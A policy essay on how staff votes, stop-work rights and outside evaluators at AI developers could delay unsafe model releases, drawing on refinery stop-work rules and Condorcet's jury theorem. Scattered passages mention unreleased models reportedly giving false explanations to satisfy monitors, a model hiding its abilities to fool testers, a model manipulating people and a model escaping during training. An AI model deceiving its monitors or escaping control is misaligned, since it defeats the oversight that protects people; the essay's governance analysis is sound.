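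Other claims about the trust's influence have weaker support. *The Filing*, a post on the anonymous blog thesythesis.ai, says the trust can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Trustees with no technical staff could then get a second opinion on a model. Having this power would not show that they had ever used it, or that a review had changed a release. Private advice to executives might matter more than any formal power, but an account of it from unnamed people is hard to check, and both Anthropic and the trustees have reasons to want the public to believe the trust is influential.

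The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a release. The trustees may never have needed to, if Anthropic's managers are as careful as they say. According to NDTV Profit, the company warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities, even if that lowered the value of their shares. Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses to sell stock and head off lawsuits, so the filing is poor evidence of how the founders or the trustees would vote if a delay became expensive.

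## Which voting rules would let staff stop an unsafe release?

Employees could stop an unsafe release through any of four powers: electing directors, vetoing changes to safety policy, voting to delay a release, or halting dangerous work as individuals. The table gives one workable version of each, with illustrative numbers.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Information | Deadline | Who can override |
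|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Annual election or vacancy | All staff | Candidates' statements and the board's record | Weeks | The other directors, if they are the majority |
| Veto over safety policy | Management proposes to weaken a safeguard | All staff | Old and new rules, management's reasons, an outside comment | 30 days | Nobody, or the board in an emergency |
| Delay vote | Petition by 5% of staff, or a model that crosses a danger threshold | All staff | Summary of test results, objections from safety staff, outside evaluators' report | Three days | The board, by a recorded vote |
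| Individual right to halt work | One employee reasonably believes the work is dangerous | That employee | Whatever the employee has seen | Immediate | Senior managers within hours, then the board |

Electing directors gives staff the widest influence but is the slowest way to stop a particular model.

A veto over safety policy works earlier, and could have blocked, for example, Anthropic's weakening of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Voters would need to see only the old and new rules and the arguments about them, so the vote would reveal few secrets about any model. But a veto wouldn't stop an executive from ignoring the existing policy. It could also keep outdated rules in place, so it should cover only changes that reduce testing or safeguards, and someone outside management should decide which changes qualify.

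With a delay vote, staff could postpone a release but not order one. A successful vote might delay the model for two weeks while testers investigate the objections. The company would have to announce each planned release early enough for staff to vote, perhaps ten days ahead. The rule should also cover models that only employees use. Axios reported in late 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

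*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives a detailed design for an individual right to halt training, meant for a hypothetical project run by the American government. Any technical employee could halt a training run by telling one designated senior person, who would carry out the order. That person would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision on resuming.

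Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse this right, but expects that requiring senior approval would limit the damage. A weaker version would only let employees request a pause. That would make sabotage harder, but a response to the request might come too late if a model was already escaping.

Managers who override a warning should have to do so on the record. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing the name of whoever overrode the warning, while letting only an independent supervisor know who had objected. Junior staff could then object without being punished for it.

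### Stop-work authority in refineries and on oil rigs

Many refineries and chemical plants already give individual workers a right to halt dangerous work, called stop-work authority. United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) includes an agreement that the union reached with a refinery in Delaware City in 2021. It works as follows:

1. A worker who believes a job is unsafe stops it and tells the supervisor and a union steward.
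2. The supervisor assesses the danger with the worker, and brings in senior managers and union safety representatives if necessary.
3. If they cannot settle the matter, the department manager and the local union president investigate and report to the refinery manager.
4. If the investigation confirms the danger, management must tell everyone not to do the job until it is safe.

The worker loses no pay, even if there turns out to be no danger. Other companies have different rules for restarting work. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, work resumes only when the affected staff and management agree. At the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, the union can take a disagreement directly to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off the job until the arbitrator decides.

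The California Legislature's analysis of a recent bill, SB 966, lists three levels of authority to stop work. Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury. Any employee may also recommend shutting down a process, but only the qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown. California's refineries have had a similar rule since 2017, and the operator does not need management's permission. An AI developer could likewise let any employee recommend a halt and let the engineer in charge of a training run order one.

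Nobody seems to have counted how often workers across the oil industry use this authority. United Steelworkers found few American studies of it. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, has claimed that all oil workers have this authority, but the union points out that the institute gave no evidence. California requires refineries to record every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down, so a count for that state should be possible.

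The available accounts conflict on whether workers will stop a job when they have doubts. An offshore drilling executive told Canadian legislators that crews often stopped because one worker was unclear about the task, according to openparliament.ca. At a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, a speaker described oil workers in the Gulf of Mexico as "very compliant" and unlikely to question authority. The National Academies also heard that workers who lack confidence tend to stop and call the office when they notice a problem.

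The evidence is better on why workers don't use their right to stop unsafe work. The United Steelworkers union lists fear of dismissal, pressure to keep production going, lack of support from colleagues, and the belief that such decisions belong to management. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they used the right. The union thinks employers are much less likely to retaliate against a group than against one person, which is an argument for giving AI workers a vote as well as an individual right.

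Offshore companies seem to worry little about false alarms. When the American offshore regulator proposed a stop-work rule, no company that commented raised the possibility that disgruntled employees might misuse it, according to the energy lawyer Ken Hurwitz. But needlessly delaying a leading AI model could be far more costly than needlessly halting work on a rig, which may last only a few hours.

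The right also doesn't help workers who don't know what is dangerous. Explosions at the Sierra Chemical Company in Nevada killed four workers, and investigators found that staff had not known the specific hazards of the materials they handled, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Worker Safety Digest*.

A developer that adopts stop-work authority should test it with drills, because Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. Frequent stops may mean that staff are alert or that the company plans its work badly. A more useful number is how many decisions managers changed after someone objected.

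### When is a majority right?

An individual halt depends on one person's judgement, while a vote combines many. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more accurate than its members. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, assumes a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance, p, of choosing correctly, and one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. With 101 voters, the chance that the majority is right is

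Σ C(101, k) p^k (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101

C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. The majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each voter is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore magnifies the voters' shared tendency to be right or wrong.

Owning valuable stock could make employees lean toward releasing most models. Suppose each employee judges 80% of safe models correctly but only 40% of dangerous ones. If half the models were dangerous, each employee would be right 60% of the time on average, but the majority would approve almost every safe model and stop only 2% of the dangerous ones. The vote's value as a safeguard therefore depends on how accurate employees are when a model is dangerous.

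Management controls the information voters rely on, so their mistakes coincide. Suppose all 101 voters rely on one summary of the test results, and it is misleading for one model in five. Each voter is right 67.5% of the time when the summary is accurate and 30% when it is misleading, which again averages 60%. The majority would be right about nearly every model with an accurate summary and wrong about nearly every model with a misleading one, so its overall accuracy would be 80% instead of 98%. Thousands of extra voters would not improve it. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, proved that enlarging a group whose votes are positively correlated can even make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size.

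A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but it does not make votes independent in Condorcet's sense, because people who have read the same misleading summary will still tend to make the same mistake.

Shared beliefs can also make a staff vote less informative. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, an employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google were also discussing the risks in private chats and at dinners. If 300 people formed their opinion in the same chat, their 300 votes may contain little more information than a few separate judgements. Still, discussion can make voters more accurate, for example when a tester explains a fault that the official summary left out.

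A model may give misleading evidence that fools everyone, including its testers, and no voting rule can correct for that. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that sources told Axios some unreleased models had given false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

### A delay vote at a 2,000-person developer

Condorcet's theorem counts both kinds of mistake equally, but failing to stop a dangerous model usually does more harm than delaying a safe one. It could therefore be reasonable to let staff delay a release with fewer than half the votes. How far below half to set the threshold depends on how often staff would raise a false alarm.

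Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff and 1,800 other employees, and everyone votes. Of every 100 planned releases, 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The table shows an invented but plausible pattern of votes.

| What staff know | Safe releases | Dangerous releases | Safety staff for delay | Others for delay | Total for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing worrying | 65 | 2 | 20 | 90 | 110 (5.5%) |
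| A false rumour of danger | 20 | 0 | 40 | 396 | 436 (21.8%) |
| A real danger known mainly to safety staff | 0 | 2 | 160 | 270 | 430 (21.5%) |
| Worrying but unclear test results | 5 | 3 | 140 | 630 | 770 (38.5%) |
| Clear evidence of danger | 0 | 3 | 180 | 990 | 1,170 (58.5%) |

The threshold then determines which releases the company delays.

| Share of staff needed for a delay | Votes needed | Safe releases delayed | Dangerous releases missed |
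|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 25 of 90 | 2 of 10 |
| 33% | 660 | 5 of 90 | 4 of 10 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 of 90 | 7 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 33% catches three more dangerous models but causes five more needless delays. Lowering it again to 20% catches another two but adds 20 needless delays. The second step is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is more than ten times as bad as a needless delay. That may well be true for a model that could help someone attack hospitals, but 33% looks more sensible for one that might give some customers bad tax advice.

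The extra testing during a delay also has to reveal the danger. If two more weeks of testing revealed it only half the time, the 33% rule would delay six dangerous models but prevent the release of only three.

The 33% threshold for delaying a release is roughly the same as requiring two-thirds of staff to approve it, except that an abstention counts against the delay under the first rule and against the release under the second. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a similar approval rule for the government project, whose board would need a supermajority to let a model move to its next stage.

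If only 60% of each group voted, 702 staff would vote for delay over the clear danger and 462 over the unclear results. The 33% threshold would then miss seven dangerous models, as many as the 50% threshold did with full turnout. Basing the threshold on votes cast would solve this, but a small, determined group could then win a ballot that most staff ignored. A company could combine this threshold with a minimum turnout.

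Real support for delay might be lower than in this example. Only a small minority of OpenAI's staff signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development, even though signing it delayed nothing. A ballot that reaches everyone should attract more votes than a petition does signatures, but a developer would need several real votes to set the threshold with any confidence.

### Whose votes count, and for how much?

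Votes should be secret, given the pressure that OpenAI's 2023 staff letter put on employees. A secret ballot does not protect the people who start the petition, but an outside body could collect their names and tell the company only that the petition had reached 5%.

Giving each employee one vote, rather than one vote per share, could change the result. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, and 100 early employees own half of the staff's stock. Only 10 of those 100 want to delay a release, but 760 of the other 1,900 do. By headcount, 38.5% of staff want a delay, which is enough under the 33% rule. If votes follow stock and people within each group own equal amounts, support falls to 25% and the release goes ahead.

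When each employee has one vote, a safety tester's vote counts the same as a recruiter's. In the example, the danger known mainly to safety staff gets almost exactly as many votes for delay as the false rumour, so no threshold based on headcount can usefully separate them. If each member of the safety staff had five votes, support for delay would rise to 38% for the real danger but stay at 21% for the rumour. At the 33% threshold, the company would then miss two dangerous models instead of four, without adding any needless delays.

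Extra votes also give management a reason to control who counts as safety staff. If executives reclassified 300 product engineers as safety staff, and those engineers voted like the rest of the workforce, support for delay in the hidden-danger case would fall to 31% and the vote would fail. The 200 original safety staff would have 36% of all votes, enough to delay any release on their own if they all agreed. An outside body should therefore keep the list of safety staff, and people should have to work in safety for a set period before they get the extra votes.

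### The voter's other shares

A voting share without economic rights, like the one NDTV Profit describes for Anthropic's employees, doesn't change how much ordinary stock its holder owns. An engineer with $5 million in ordinary stock would still have as much to gain from an early release as in the earlier model of an employee's vote.

Barring employees with large holdings from voting would change the incentives, but it would exclude many of the people who know the technology best. Limits on share sales are less drastic, but in that model even a ban would change the engineer's incentives only slightly. If the engineer could sell half the stock after the release had raised its price by 10% and before anyone discovered the fault, the expected gain would be $470,000, compared with $440,000 under a ban. To oppose the release, the engineer would have to count an accident as a personal loss of $23.5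 million, compared with $22 million under a ban.

Such a ban is still worth having at a listed company, because employees who know that a ballot is coming may have information that other investors lack. It could run from the announcement of a vote until some weeks after the release. It should also cover sales at a fixed price. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic bought back shares from staff in 2025, it paid the price from a funding round in March. If a sale like that took place just after a vote, employees would receive the same price however investors judged the release. But the company could cancel the sale, and fear of that could give employees a strong reason to vote with management.

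Keeping delays short would probably do more than limiting sales, because employees can more easily vote for a delay that costs the company little.

### What should voters read?

Staff need information that management has not filtered. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) identifies a weak point in OpenAI's procedure. The board relies on the Safety Advisory Group for its information, but the chief executive appoints the group, and it can recommend ignoring a danger that the testers found. Caputo suggests protecting the group's members from dismissal, having the board approve their appointment, and paying for their work from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

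Outside evaluators could give voters a report separate from management's summary. If each misled voters about one model in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would mislead voters about only one model in 25. But the mistakes would not be completely unrelated, since a model that hides its abilities could fool both sets of testers. Voters would also have to decide which report to believe when the two disagreed.

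Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this falls short of real supervision, because bank supervisors also have independent funding, a formal way to escalate concerns and the power to act. Letting evaluators trigger a staff vote on delaying a release by publishing an objection could partly make up for their lack of power to stop it themselves.

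People who know about a fault can sometimes persuade management without a vote. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) attributed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. A formal voting right matters most when managers hear such a warning and still want to release the model.

### Leaks, slowness, factions and capture

If thousands of staff vote on a release, any of them could leak what they read. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) warn in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* that each voter who learns of a dangerous technique could pass it to a criminal, and that larger electorates create more opportunities for misinformation. But voters don't need to know the technique. They could learn from a summary that a model helped testers break into a protected network, without learning how.

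A developer could also choose 101 employees by lot and let only them read the full results. This staff jury would usually reach the same decision as the whole workforce would with the same information. If 38.5% of staff favoured a delay, at least a third of the jurors would do so in about 87% of draws. Jurors would have time to question the testers, which could make them better informed than voters in a company-wide ballot, but they would be easier to identify and pressure.

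Voting is too slow for emergencies. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A ballot in June would probably have failed because nobody could yet have explained the danger to voters. An engineer with the right to halt a suspicious run could have acted in May without a full explanation. For a planned release, three days of voting adds little delay if it takes place during the final tests.

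Factions are a greater risk at low thresholds. Under the 20% rule, 400 employees could delay every release, perhaps to win higher pay or to protest against a military contract. Staff also disagree about whether development should continue. Some of Axios's sources thought the company could fix its models, while others wanted training to stop altogether. The rules could require petitioners to name a specific danger and a test that would show whether it is real, and allow only one delay per release unless that test found a problem. People who oppose all further development could still use the vote, but they would have to find a new fault each time.

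Management could also sway the vote through the wording of the question. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the July petition succeeded partly because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that one was needed yet. An executive could instead word a ballot question to make delay sound extreme. Fixed wording, such as "Should the company postpone this release for two weeks to complete the following test?", would prevent that.

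An outside body can set the ballot wording and count the votes, but it cannot stop a chief executive from promoting loyal employees and dismissing troublesome ones, which could change the electorate over several years. A staff veto over safety policy would offer some protection if it also covered changes to the voting rules, but staff would need to win that veto while enough of them were still willing to use it.
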